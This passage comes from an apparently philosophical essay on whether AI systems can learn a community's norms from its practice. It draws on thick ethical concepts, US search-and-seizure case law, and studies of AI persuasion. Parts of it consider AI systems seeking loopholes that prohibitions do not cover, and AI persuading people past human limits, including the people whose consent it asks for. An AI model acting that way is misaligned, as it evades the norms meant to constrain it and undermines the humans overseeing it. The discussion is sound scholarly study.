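*x* is good, and *x* has some properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution that has them good.

The analysis doesn't specify which properties make a distribution good. One person may think equality does, and another may think rewarding merit does. They share a concept of justice but disagree about where it applies. But someone who called helping a stranger distributively just would be misusing the concept, because helping a stranger is not a distribution.

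They treat one sense of "selfish" in a similar way. Suppose someone chooses 10 units of happiness for himself over 11 for another person. A strict impartialist would call this selfish. Someone who thinks people may give their own happiness some extra weight might disagree, but would still call it selfish to choose 10 units for oneself over 1,000 for another person. A learner who knew only the descriptive part of the concept, that it concerns favouring oneself over others, could not tell how much of this a community counts as selfish.

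The other kind of analysis puts a second evaluation inside the description. On this account, courage in many cases means accepting harm for the sake of goods greater than the harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation was worth their deaths, whereas a man who dies to save a nickel from a robber is foolhardy. Cruelty means causing something bad while wanting it or being indifferent to it. This definition accounts for both of Putnam's examples. The surgeons were not cruel, because they neither wanted their patients' pain nor were indifferent to it, and the corrupter is cruel because he deliberately deprives the victim of a great good.

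Elstein and Hurka thus accept that nobody can tell which acts are cruel without making some evaluations, so their analysis does not help a learner that has only neutral descriptions, though it does help one that can study how a community evaluates things in other parts of its practice. They point out that if preserving Greece was worth dying for, it was also worth refusing money for, so the same judgement matters to both courage and integrity. In the care home, a machine could learn how bad the staff consider fresh grief from the way they break news to families and comfort the bereaved, then use this to interpret the rule against cruelty. This supports the defenders' claim that the evidence is in the practice, provided that the practice covers much more than one rule.

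Elstein and Hurka also distinguish the acts to which a community would apply a word from the acts to which the word truly applies. To predict which acts the staff will call cruel, a machine needs to know what they think is bad, which it can investigate like any other fact about people. Knowing which acts are cruel requires a value judgement about what is bad, and the staff could all be mistaken about that.

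### Whether "rude" contains an evaluation

Pekka Väyrynen doubts that evaluation is part of what thick words such as "rude" mean. On his view, people usually convey disapproval when they call something rude, but the disapproval comes from how they use the word. Simon Blackburn had earlier made a similar suggestion about "frugal", which is often praise but becomes a criticism when said of a dinner host.

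In *Shapelessness in context*, Väyrynen argues that factors unrelated to evaluation can explain why neutral descriptions fail to capture evaluative words, and that many non-evaluative words would be shapeless too. If this is right, thick words may be less unusual than McDowell's argument suggests. Sensitivity to context is a likely factor. How offensive a remark must be to count as rude may vary with the setting, and "generous" can concern money, time or emotional support. Wittgenstein's best-known example of a word without a single defining feature is "game", which covers chess, football and solitaire, but the lack of such a feature doesn't mean that a person must love games to learn the word.

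This reply weakens the step from "no neutral definition exists" to "the learner needs an evaluative outlook", but it is less useful to a machine that has no idea what people mind. The context that makes a remark rude at a funeral and harmless in a pub is largely what the people there would mind. The machine could record their reactions as neutral facts, but to predict reactions it hadn't seen, it would have to know something about the concerns behind them.

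### Holding, representing and matching values

The dispute conflates three things a learner might need. The learner might have to hold the community's values, which in the care home would mean thinking cruelty is bad. It might only have to represent those values accurately, so that it can work out what the staff would object to. Or it might only have to match the staff's verdicts, without any account of what they care about.

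A change in a community's beliefs can show whether a machine represents the community's values or only matches its past verdicts. Suppose a fishing town punishes cruelty to animals but boils lobsters alive, because everyone there believes that lobsters feel nothing. If biologists then convince the townspeople that lobsters suffer, a machine that represents the town's concern about suffering will expect people to start calling the practice cruel, while one that only matches past verdicts will keep predicting that nobody objects. If the town keeps boiling lobsters anyway, only a machine that is itself opposed to animal suffering will think the town is doing wrong. Likewise, only a learner that valued undisturbed readers would have thought the ruling on headphones pointless.

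Holding, representing and matching values fit different readings of "without separate values".

| What the learner does | Readings it can satisfy | Could it predict verdicts in new cases, if McDowell is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the community's values | (a) | Yes |
| Represents the values without holding them | (a) and (b) | Yes |
| Matches verdicts from non-evaluative features alone | (a), (b) and (c) | Not reliably |

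McDowell's argument, if sound, would therefore refute only reading (c), under which the learner uses no evaluative content even in describing other people. It would not refute reading (a), because a learner could acquire the outlook from the community, as children do, without a designer's list. It would not refute reading (b) either, because McDowell allows that someone can predict without sharing the admiration. Critics of norm-following AI will need another argument to show that the machine must have values of its own.

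They might point out that Williams's observer has values too. The visitor who rejects the village's ideas about modesty has probably been embarrassed or shocked by something else, and can draw on that to imagine how the villagers feel about a dance. Her success shows that one can understand values one does not share, but not that a learner that had never minded anything could understand them. A language model has been trained on many accounts of what it is like to mind things, and these might take the place of experience. How well such models predict people's judgements in unfamiliar cases is better evidence on this point than philosophical argument.

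Under reading (b), a machine still cannot judge whether the staff are right, just as it could not judge Mississippi's vagrancy law. This hardly matters in ordinary work, because a carer who reliably avoids what the staff would call cruel is following the rule. But it matters a great deal if the staff have got used to treating residents badly and no longer call it cruel.

Understanding a community's values does not make anyone act on them either. A skilled torturer knows what his victims will find cruel and uses that knowledge to hurt them. A machine that represents the care home's values without holding them needs something else to make it comply, such as a standing aim of doing what the community would approve of. This aim could be called a value, but it is a single aim and not a list, so it seems compatible with reading (a). The designer who supplies it still has to decide whose approval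 counts, because the residents and their families might call things cruel that the staff do not.

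## How courts have extended norms to new technology

A machine that has learned what a community cares about still has to work out what this implies for things the community has never encountered. Courts face the same task with inventions that earlier judges did not foresee. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution has banned "unreasonable searches and seizures" since 1791. Judges have had to apply those words to wiretaps, heat sensors and, in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police use of Google's location records to find a bank robber.

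### From telephone wires to phone locations

By the early twentieth century, it was settled that officers generally needed a warrant to search a home and needed none to watch a suspect in the street. These rules fit at least two purposes, protecting property from trespass and protecting private life from officials. The two purposes seldom led to different results, because an officer usually had to enter a home to learn what people said there.

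The telephone made it possible to intrude on people's privacy without trespassing on their property. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents investigating bootleggers in Seattle tapped telephone lines from the street and from the basement of an office building. The Court held, five to four, that this was not a search. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the agents had only listened, without entering the suspects' property or taking anything. He added that Congress could pass a law to protect the privacy of telephone calls.

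Justice Brandeis dissented. He argued that the amendment's drafters could not have imagined a wiretap, but had meant to protect people from every unjustified intrusion on their privacy, whatever means the government used. He also cited an 1878 case in which the Court had said that officials needed a warrant to open sealed letters in the post, and he saw no real difference between a letter and a telephone call.

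Brandeis's view prevailed in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after agents recorded a gambler's calls with a microphone on the outside of a public phone booth. Under *Olmstead* this was not a search, but the Court abandoned the requirement of physical entry and said that the amendment "protects people, not places". The majority reasoned in a single sentence that denying privacy to a caller in a closed booth would ignore the "vital role" that the public telephone had come to play in private communication. Under the test that Justice Harlan added, which courts still use, the person must have expected privacy and society must be prepared to call that expectation reasonable.

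Justice Black, the only dissenter, objected that eavesdropping was an old practice, and that the drafters knew people listened under windows and could have banned it. This is a good point, because it suggests the early record was not perfectly balanced between property and privacy. But the drafters' silence about a listener at one window is weak evidence of what they would have said about officials who could listen to any house with a telephone.

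*Katz* left open which expectations were reasonable. The Court soon held that people have no protected privacy in information they hand to a business, such as bank records or the telephone numbers they dial. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In 1983 the Court also allowed police to follow a car on public roads using a radio beeper, though it warned that more sweeping surveillance might call for "different constitutional principles".

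Both lines of precedent mattered in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a wireless carrier's record of the cell towers to which a suspect's phone had connected, without a warrant. The record showed his location an average of 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The third-party doctrine seemed to allow this, because the carrier already had the information. But five justices had agreed in 2012 that using a GPS device to monitor a car's movements could invade the driver's privacy.

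The Court ruled for Carpenter by five votes to four. It reasoned that before the digital age, police rarely followed anyone for long because it was difficult and costly, and people had come to expect that they wouldn't. It also reasoned that people don't share their location with a phone company in the ordinary sense, since they can hardly live without a phone. But the Court limited its decision to records covering seven days or more, and it left open whether police could request records of every phone near a particular place.

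After a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia in 2019, a magistrate issued a geofence warrant, which requires a company to report the phones inside a virtual boundary around a crime scene. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. Police narrowed the list to nine, saw where those nine had gone over two hours, and obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

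The federal appeals court split seven to seven over whether this was a search. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that it was. Google's records were more precise than those in *Carpenter*, locating a phone to within about 20 metres about every two minutes. The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little, but the majority answered that whether something is a search does not depend on how much the police find. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

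The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. The majority replied that Google repeatedly prompts people to turn it on, and warns Android users that their devices may not "work correctly" without it. The majority did not decide whether this warrant made the search reasonable. Judges who accept the nearest precedent can still disagree about the next case. Justice Barrett said she had no quarrel with *Carpenter*, but she dissented because she thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

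### Ownership up to the heavens

Aviation raised a similar problem for property law. Under an old maxim, whoever owns the soil also owns the space above it, up to the heavens. Courts had applied the maxim to disputes over objects such as overhanging eaves and wires strung across a yard, where it made no difference how far up the ownership went. Taken literally, it would make a plane crossing the country trespass on every property it flew over.

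The Causby family raised chickens near an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina. During the Second World War, military planes coming in to land passed 83 feet above their property. About 150 chickens flew into walls in fright and died, and the family gave up the business. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), Justice Douglas wrote that the old maxim that land ownership extends to the sky "has no place in the modern world". Congress had already declared the upper air a public highway. But Douglas held that landowners must still control the air just above the ground, because otherwise they could not build or plant trees. The flights were so low and frequent that they directly interfered with the Causbys' use of their land, so the government had taken property and had to pay for it. Douglas did not say at what height a landowner's rights end.

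Before aeroplanes, it hardly mattered whether the maxim gave owners complete control of a column of air or only protected their use of the land. In *Causby*, the Court kept the second purpose and dropped the first. Existing practice gave this choice some support, since eaves and wires interfere with the use of land and Congress had spoken about the upper air. But Douglas also thought that letting landowners sue over every flight would be absurd, which presupposes that air travel is worth having. When courts extended the rule about wild animals to oil, they mainly lacked a fact about reservoirs. In *Causby*, the Court had the facts and still had to weigh ownership against air travel.

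### Restoring an earlier balance

The legal scholar Orin Kerr thinks that when new tools change how much power the police have, judges in search cases usually try to restore the earlier level. *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) asks readers to imagine a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Police may watch people in public and question them, but they need good grounds to make an arrest and ordinarily a warrant to search a home. In Kerr's account, a new tool changes how much power these rules give the police, even if the rules stay the same. Judges then tighten the rules if the police have gained power and loosen them if they have lost it.

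In 2001, for example, the Court considered agents who used a thermal imager from the street to detect heat from a house where they suspected a man was growing marijuana under lamps. In Year Zero, they would have had to go inside to learn how warm it was, so requiring a warrant for the imager restored the earlier protection. Cars, by contrast, helped criminals evade the police, and courts let officers with good grounds search a car without a warrant.

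The theory also explains why the law protects what people say on the telephone but not the numbers they dial. Before telephones, conspirators had to travel to meet. Police could see who met whom but could not listen behind closed doors, and the two telephone rulings together preserve that division. Most callers probably expect both to be private, so a theory based on what people expect would have trouble explaining why the numbers are not protected.

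On this account, judges take the purpose largely from the practice. They look for the balance in the old rules and need not think that balance is good. Kerr accepts that Year Zero may give the police too much or too little power. A learner could therefore try to restore the balance even under reading (b), which forbids the learner from making its own value judgements.

It would still have to decide what to compare. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in Chatrie's case but not the majority's reasoning, asked why following a man digitally for two hours should invade his privacy when an officer could follow him in person for just as long. Measured against that officer, the police have gained little. They have gained much more if the question is what they can learn after a crime, since no officer could have gone back in time to find out who had been near a credit union. The old rules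 fit both comparisons because nobody had needed to distinguish them.

A learner would also need to know whether to restore the balance at all. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and railways, telephones and the internet have made far more of life into interstate commerce. Kerr points out that courts treated this as a reason to let federal power grow, and nobody on the Court proposes returning it to its Year Zero level. In *Causby*, the Court also let the landowner's share of the sky shrink. The learner could discover from many decisions that courts restore the balance in search cases and not in commerce cases, but it could not discover from them what to do in a new field with no cases.

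Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that Kerr's theory of equilibrium adjustment does not easily explain many of the Court's decisions or help with the hardest current issues. He also considers it just a form of originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. Kerr, in *Defending Equilibrium Adjustment*, answers that the theory is about maintaining the status quo. He had already conceded some exceptions, including searches of people on probation, where he thinks the Court made a contemporary policy judgement. He has since grown more confident, and Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes him calling the theory the Court's "adopted methodology". The 2026 majority gives him some support by repeating the aim of preserving the degree of privacy that existed when the amendment was adopted.

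### Starting from the norms of a setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a different account, contextual integrity, which she set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She starts from the norms about information that already hold in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a school. Such a norm concerns who passes on what kind of information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. For example, a doctor whose patient confides a drinking problem may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

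When a new practice breaks one of these norms, Nissenbaum counts that against it but does not treat it as decisive. She then compares the old and new practices on matters such as harm, freedom and fairness, and on how well each serves the setting's goals and values. If a hospital started selling records to employers, patients who feared for their jobs would hide their symptoms, so the sale would work against the goal of making people well. Sending the same records automatically to an emergency department might also break the old norm, but it could serve that goal better than the norm did.

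This account makes sense of the Court's reluctance to apply the third-party doctrine, which treats information as open to the police once anyone else has it, to phones. Nissenbaum would say that someone who gives Google their location to get directions has shared it on particular terms, and that the police are a new recipient on different terms.

But a newcomer first has to decide which established norm the new practice resembles. Justices Gorsuch and Alito made sensible comparisons that lead to opposite results. Gorsuch compared the location record to a diary that Chatrie had left in someone else's care. Alito, in dissent, compared it to the files of a travel agency that gave a customer advice in return for keeping a detailed record of the customer's road trips. He argued that, until at least the late nineteenth century, the customer could not have objected under the Fourth Amendment if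 a grand jury had demanded those files.

A learner could find many of a setting's ends in the practice. People say that hospitals exist to make patients well, and much of what hospitals do confirms it. But Nissenbaum also asks whether a practice is fair and respects people's freedom, and these standards do not belong to any one setting. Somebody has to weigh them against the setting's own ends. Dworkin's interpreter makes a similar judgement in choosing the purpose that best justifies a practice. Weighing these standards lets Nissenbaum criticise an established norm, which Kerr's restoring judge cannot do, but a learner that did the weighing itself would no longer satisfy reading (b).

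### Whether judges found the purpose or chose it

Sceptics think that judges choose the outcome they want and then describe it as continuity. Kerr reports that some of them say justices are "looking in a mirror" when they consult society's expectations of privacy. Gorsuch complained in 2026 that nobody knows whether Harlan's test concerns the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they ought to expect. Blackman (2011), in *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr's new article*, reports a similar objection to Kerr's own theory. Greenfield argues that the supposed equilibrium is the balance as a very select group sees it, not something society has agreed on.

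The votes give the sceptics some support. Taft and Brandeis disagreed despite having the same precedents, as did the fourteen appeals judges who split evenly over *Chatrie*. The Supreme Court now calls Brandeis's dissent "vindicated" and says that it is applying an existing principle to a new technology, the location database. If later courts had sided with Taft, they could have given an equally continuous account based on physical entry. Alito gave much of that account in his dissent, where he described *Carpenter* as a stark departure from two centuries of law.

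Defenders of the judges reply that the precedents left them far less freedom than this suggests. Nobody in these cases argued that police need a warrant to watch a man walk down the street, or that they can search his home whenever they like. Four years after *Katz* adopted a new approach to privacy, the Court reaffirmed the old rule that police may send an undercover agent without a warrant. Judges with different theories have also reached the same result. Gorsuch rejects Harlan's test, but he still found that police had searched Chatrie's records, because he considered them Chatrie's property.

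They can also point out that people later accepted the rulings. The Court has applied *Katz* for almost sixty years, and a year after the decision Congress passed a law that generally requires a court order for a wiretap. But this acceptance is weak evidence, since people may accept a rule simply because a court has announced it.

Practice before *Katz* is more informative. Wiretapping was already a crime in Washington State when the agents tapped Olmstead's lines there. In 1934, with *Olmstead* still in force, Congress forbade people to intercept telephone calls and disclose what they heard. These laws suggest that many people cared about the privacy of calls, and not only about trespass, long before the Court agreed. A learner in 1928 might reasonably have sided with Taft if it had studied only decisions about searches, but it would have had good reason to side with Brandeis if it had also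 studied the rules about letters and the state laws against wiretapping.

This supports the defenders of norm-following AI more than the sceptics admit. A learner could have found in the practice the purpose of protecting private life, if it had looked beyond one line of cases. But it could not have learned from the practice how to weigh that purpose against catching a robber when police want two hours of location data. The justices seem to have chosen how to weigh the two, within the limits set by the practice.

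### Borrowing legal interpretation for AI

Some AI researchers now want machines to use the same methods. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2026) proposes designing AI systems to follow legal rules, to reason about unclear cases as lawyers do, and to borrow legal structures such as an agent's duties to the person who employs it. It argues that the documents AI companies write to guide their systems leave too much unclear. An instruction such as "uphold fairness" may come with only a few short examples, whereas courts have built up many decided cases and ways of reading them.

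Kolt and colleagues describe several ways an AI system could handle new situations. It could reason by analogy from a collection of past decisions, which other researchers have begun to build. It could apply the canons of interpretation, conventional rules for reading legal texts that tell a judge, among other things, which sources to consult. Or it could look to a rule's purpose and to general principles such as justice and fairness, as Dworkin did. Kolt and colleagues concede that AI systems cannot yet make the complex normative judgements that analogy requires, or reason well enough to apply general principles, but they expect these abilities to improve.

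They deliberately avoid choosing between rival theories of law, and they list the method of interpretation among the decisions that designers must make. But the choice of method can decide a case. A system that reasoned from the older precedents about business records, as Alito did, would have let police collect Chatrie's data without a warrant, while one that reasoned from the amendment's purpose, as the majority did, would have required a warrant. Under reading (a), no designer gives the system a list of values. A designer who only picks a method meets that condition, but may still have settled in advance how some disputes between privacy and policing will come out.

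Kolt and colleagues see law's institutions as its main advantage. Legislators answer to the public, judges give reasons, and both can change a rule that works badly. A machine that copied only a judge's reasoning would not thereby have a judge's authority, and people would need a way to appeal its conclusions.

Courts can also wait until a technology and its uses are stable enough for judges to see what has changed, and Kerr thinks they generally should. But people have to act in the meantime. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, Google had moved the data onto users' own devices and said it could no longer answer such requests. An AI system helping the police in 2019 would have had no ruling to follow. It could have asked a magistrate for a warrant without knowing whether one was needed, as the officers in Virginia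 did.

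## Situations beyond human powers

The police officers who tapped telephones and collected phone locations had new tools, but they used them for something officers had always done, which was to find out what a suspect said or where he went. AI systems may one day do things that nobody has ever been able to do. The second objection to the reply that practice already contains a norm's purpose concerns conduct of this kind:

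1. A community's practice records its responses only to what people have been able to do.
2. Many norms work because people are slow, can be in only one place at a time, forget most of what they see and seldom change one another's minds. Nobody mentions these limits, because nobody has been able to exceed them.
3. Superhuman AI systems would exceed them.
4. So the practice contains no verdicts on what such systems could do, and its verdicts on similar human conduct may mislead a learner.

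Suppose a town council lets anyone speak for three minutes at a public hearing. Councillors take a full room as a sign that residents care, since each speaker has given up an evening. The hearing then moves online, and one resident's AI system sends ten thousand agents to speak, all of them polite and within the time limit. A learner comparing their speeches with those from past hearings would find nothing wrong with any of them.

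This goes further than underdetermination. In the library, a call from an empty room could have shown whether the ban on calls was meant to protect readers. But ordinary hearings, however many the council held, could not have shown whether their purpose was to let people speak or to find out how many of them care, because nobody could speak ten thousand times.

### Four kinds of novelty

The objection does not apply equally to everything new. Take the norm that people may try to persuade their neighbours how to vote, as long as they are honest and leave when asked. At least four kinds of novelty might test it:

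- A new instance of a familiar type, such as a canvasser for a party that somebody founded last month.
- A new technology, such as text messages that volunteers send instead of knocking on doors.
- A changed background condition, where the conduct looks the same but something the norm relied on has gone. For example, one party's volunteers might suddenly be able to answer any argument within a second, while the other party's could not.
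- An option no human ever had, such as talking privately with every voter in the country on the same evening, and adjusting each conversation in light of all the others.

The objection fails for the new party's canvasser and is weak for the text messages. People would have to decide what "leave when asked" means for a text, but could probably agree that it means to stop texting. The courts' experience with the telephone suggests that new technology can raise much harder questions, though the courts still got a good deal of guidance from the older record.

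A changed background condition is more dangerous than an option nobody has had before, because the practice already contains a verdict, which may be wrong. Communities have coped with some such changes, as when a pandemic gave face masks an obvious purpose. But a learner can tell from a record that a norm depends on something only if that thing has varied. Levels of illness have varied, but no human has ever been able to answer every argument within a second. With a new option, the learner may find no verdict, or may find that each small part of the conduct is permitted and wrongly conclude that the whole is too.

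Defenders can point out that people's abilities vary somewhat and that communities respond to the extremes. A casino lets customers remember cards, but it may ask a skilled card counter to leave although he has broken no rule of the game. Officials tend to give less weight to a thousand copies of one letter than to a thousand letters people wrote themselves. A learner could infer from such cases that some permissions depend on most people being unable to make much use of them. But it would have to extrapolate very far from a card counter to a machine that remembers every face in a city.

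### Limits that nobody had to mention

A commenter on Shah's 2019 proposal asked what would happen if a machine followed human norms with far more skill than any human. The commenter imagined a community that lets people say whatever they like and encourages them to be interesting. Among humans, this produces conversation that is not totally dull. A much more capable system might find a sequence of words so absorbing that it in effect took over the listener's brain. The system would have broken no norm and would have excelled by the community's stated standard.

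Shah agreed that this was a potential problem. He grouped it with the danger that powerful AI will change technology so quickly that norms have to change quickly too. Another reader said that the media already amplify controversy at the expense of truth, which suggests that a norm of being interesting can go wrong well before anyone has superhuman skill.

Knowing the norm's purpose would help in this case. People encourage interesting conversation because they enjoy it and learn from it, and a listener who cannot look away may do neither. People also worry about a child who cannot put down a game, however much the child wants to keep playing, so the practice contains some evidence of this purpose. The example is therefore a problem for a machine that copies permissions, but less clearly for one that has learned their purpose.

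Shah's own post suggests why permissions are a particular weakness. Norms are mostly prohibitions, which is part of their appeal to him, but he warned that a sufficiently intelligent system with a goal of its own will probably find the nearest plan that the prohibitions do not cover. People look for loopholes too, but they have never been able to go very far beyond what norms cover. In reply to a commenter, Shah said that such plans seemed very likely if designers fixed the norms in advance and never updated them.

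The commenter on Zhi-Xuan's talk who thought anything short of enlightened compliance would be awful had a broader worry. He argued that our norms are meant for beings with human habits, morals and limitations, and work only among humans. He thought they would fail in a society of octopuses, even if the octopuses studied humans to find out what the rules achieve. For example, a vote by show of hands works only if each voter raises one hand.

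His other example was lobbying. He suggested that our norms may assume a certain balance between people's power to persuade and their power to resist persuasion, and that AI would upset it. Our norms let anyone put a case to an official, partly because officials can usually judge arguments about as well as lobbyists can make them. Kerr's judges try to restore a similar balance in search cases, and one could try to do the same for lobbying by giving officials AI systems of their own. But the commenter admitted that norms about lobbying are already inadequate, so the old balance may not be worth restoring.

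### AI systems against champion debaters

Persuasion beyond human ability is no longer hypothetical. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

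The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in every group except the randomly chosen workers could win up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
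| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. It did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. (The last row comes from an analysis that compares each group with the AI in its own experiment. In that analysis, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

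The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as short and as slow as the debaters'. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were almost entirely unable to tell which partners had made things up.

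The limit on how fast people can write had therefore had an effect that no norm of debate mentions. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to the fast or the slow AI, so there is good evidence that pace caused much of the difference, but the evidence that the number of claims explains it is only correlational. The interface may also have exaggerated the human disadvantage, since persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

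The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new gift months later. All the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers in writing, so a trusted friend or a face-to-face conversation might be more persuasive. A single conversation with the AI is evidently far from taking over anyone's brain, though the AI could keep having conversations with the same person.

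Existing practice may not show whether a community would permit this kind of persuasion, because most communities approve of informing people and disapprove of overwhelming them, and the AI arguably did both. We praise a teacher who has all the facts at hand, but dislike a salesman who talks so fast that the customer cannot think. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion by AI could leave citizens better informed or overwhelm them with information. Many countries give people who buy at the door a few days to cancel, which suggests that a relevant purpose is to give people time to think. But participants felt they had learned more from the fast AI than from the slow one, and someone learning the norm from practice would normally count that in the fast AI's favour.

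The experiment with the slow AI suggests that if precedents stop applying once a system exceeds human limits, designers could build those limits back in. A system that wrote at human speed would be doing something people have long done to one another, so existing practice would offer more guidance about it. This would make the system much less useful, though perhaps not in every role. Designers would also need to know which limits matter. The slow AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, and its design allowed it to talk to a million people at once. World-class debaters have always been rare, and norms about political argument may depend on that rarity as well as on how fast debaters can type.

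### Whether norms can keep up

Shah's answer to superhuman skill was that norms can change. He said it was too early to tell how serious the problem of systems finding gaps in the norms was, but that things might be fine if norms evolved as fast as the world did. Communities have often failed to change their norms that quickly. The Supreme Court, for example, took almost forty years to reverse its first ruling on wiretaps.

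Norms usually change because someone harmed by a new kind of conduct complains, others take up the complaint, and sanctions follow. Superhuman persuasion could stop this process at the start, since the person persuaded may see nothing to complain about. Participants in the experiments could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information. A learner watching for sanctions would mistake the lack of complaints for approval, much as the newcomer in the library might mistake staff's failure to notice a photograph for permission.

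Even when a norm does change in time, a learner has found the new verdict in the old practice only if something in that practice led people to it. If the council discounts the ten thousand speeches because it has always wanted to know how many residents care, it is applying an old concern to a new fact. But if it has to decide how much a resident's right to use any tool she likes should count against her neighbours' chance to be heard, and nobody has ever had to weigh those two things, it is making a new value judgement. If members reach the same answer independently, before discussing it, that might be a sign that the answer came from the old practice. This is not conclusive, since their agreement might also come from a shared human nature that no record describes.

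### Asking first and moving slowly

Under Zhi-Xuan's proposal, a system that is uncertain what the norms require would often ask people how to extend them instead of acting on its best guess. She suggests adding a norm that AI systems should generally get the consent of the relevant decision-making body before they revise a rule or act under a new one. The systems could point out that two laws conflict, or propose a way to extend one, but people would decide whether to make the change.

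This seems a good way for a machine to behave, and it satisfies reading (b), under which the machine makes no value judgements of its own. The people who answer still have to make such judgements. The commenter phillchris, who feared that a majority might agree to exploit a minority, asked how designers should structure this process, whom the systems should consult and what should count as a single piece of moral data. If designers required unanimity, he argued, a system would never get any data, because reasonable people will go on disagreeing about basic moral matters. If a designer instead lets a majority or an expert panel decide, that choice could settle many unprecedented cases before anyone asks about them.

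Asking also works only if the system that asks doesn't influence the answers. A system that can move a stranger's opinion by 13 points in 15 minutes might do so while explaining the options, even unintentionally. Asking for permission relies on human limits that are easy to overlook. A manager can usually follow a junior employee's explanation and spot what it leaves out. One remedy would be to have a different system, or a person with nothing to gain, ask the question.

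Zhi-Xuan does offer a method that needs no precedents. She conjectures that systems which consider what would happen if every agent acted as they do would avoid seeking power without limit, because if everyone sought it, they would exhaust shared resources or end up in damaging conflict. The method works well for the council, since the hearing would never end if every resident sent ten thousand speakers. It is less helpful for persuasion. If every party had a tireless AI advocate, voters might hear the best case for each side or stop listening altogether, and somebody would have to judge which outcome was more likely and how bad it would be.

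Zhi-Xuan agreed that the comparison with octopuses had some merit, but thought it would apply strongly only once AI services ran most of the economy. For the near future, she expected AI mostly to help people with existing tasks, for which existing norms or modest extensions of them would be enough. Communities would have time to adjust if systems were introduced gradually, in roles that people already understand and govern well. She conceded that this was a big "if", and that a sharper transition would make the objection very relevant, though she thought aligning AI with everyone's preferences would be even harder.

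Introducing systems gradually addresses the problem that a record of practice can show whether a norm depends on some condition only if that condition has varied. A community that meets systems twice as fast as a person, and later ten times as fast, gets a chance to see which of its norms depended on speed. It then makes several small extrapolations instead of one enormous one, with new practice to learn from at each step. The plan assumes that problems appear at a scale where people can still correct them, and some may not. For example, persuasive systems might do no harm when a town has only a few of them, but might decide an election when there are a million.

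Another commenter on the talk doubted that we have the intellectual tools to design new roles and norms. The commenter cited China, which failed to create suitable institutions during the industrial revolution and suffered decades of conflict. The commenter added that past evidence and intuitions will be much less useful for systems whose abilities lie outside the human range. One historical case is weak support for such a general claim, since other countries did adapt their institutions to factories and railways. However, none of those countries did so by consulting a practice that was already complete.

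### Verdicts at machine speed

The Knight First Amendment Institute's research agenda goes further, with citizens' bodies and real or predicted juries meant to issue verdicts as fast as AI systems need them.

Human juries are slow, so most of the fast answers would have to come from predictions. A predictor learns from past verdicts, and it is likely to be least reliable where no past verdict resembles the new case. The operators would check it against real juries, but most of the questions would be routine, so an average score could hide this weakness. They would do better to send a jury the strangest questions first and have the agent wait for the answer, although the agent would then get fast answers mainly in cases that resemble past ones.

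The agenda's mathematics does not address this gap, because it assumes a classification scheme that already covers every action in every situation. The agenda defines an agent's "sanction regret" as the number of sanctionable actions it takes beyond those of an agent that follows the community's scheme perfectly. This is a sensible measure for familiar conduct, because it counts breaches even when nobody would have noticed them. But when nobody has classified the conduct, there is nothing to count until the institution rules on it. The agenda acknowledges that one cannot always tell beforehand how an institution will classify something.

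The agenda compares a normatively competent agent to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", the fair-minded observer Smith says people imagine judging their conduct. Smith's moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, even when nobody would blame her. A juror who asked what such an observer would think of a superhuman persuader might get some help from existing standards about honesty and pressure. But to decide whether the persuader deserved blame, rather than whether people would blame it, she would have to rely on her own judgement of what matters. The machine could follow norms without values of its own because the institutions would have people continually exercise theirs.

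That design is reasonable. Courts and legislatures already work this way, and according to the agenda, a stable legal order lets a community change its rules without upsetting everything else. Once a jury has ruled, its verdict and reasons become part of the practice, and a learner can study them like any others. However, the defenders have moved from claiming that the purpose is already in the practice to claiming, in these cases, that people can add to the practice when they need to.

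### When AI shapes the norms it learns from

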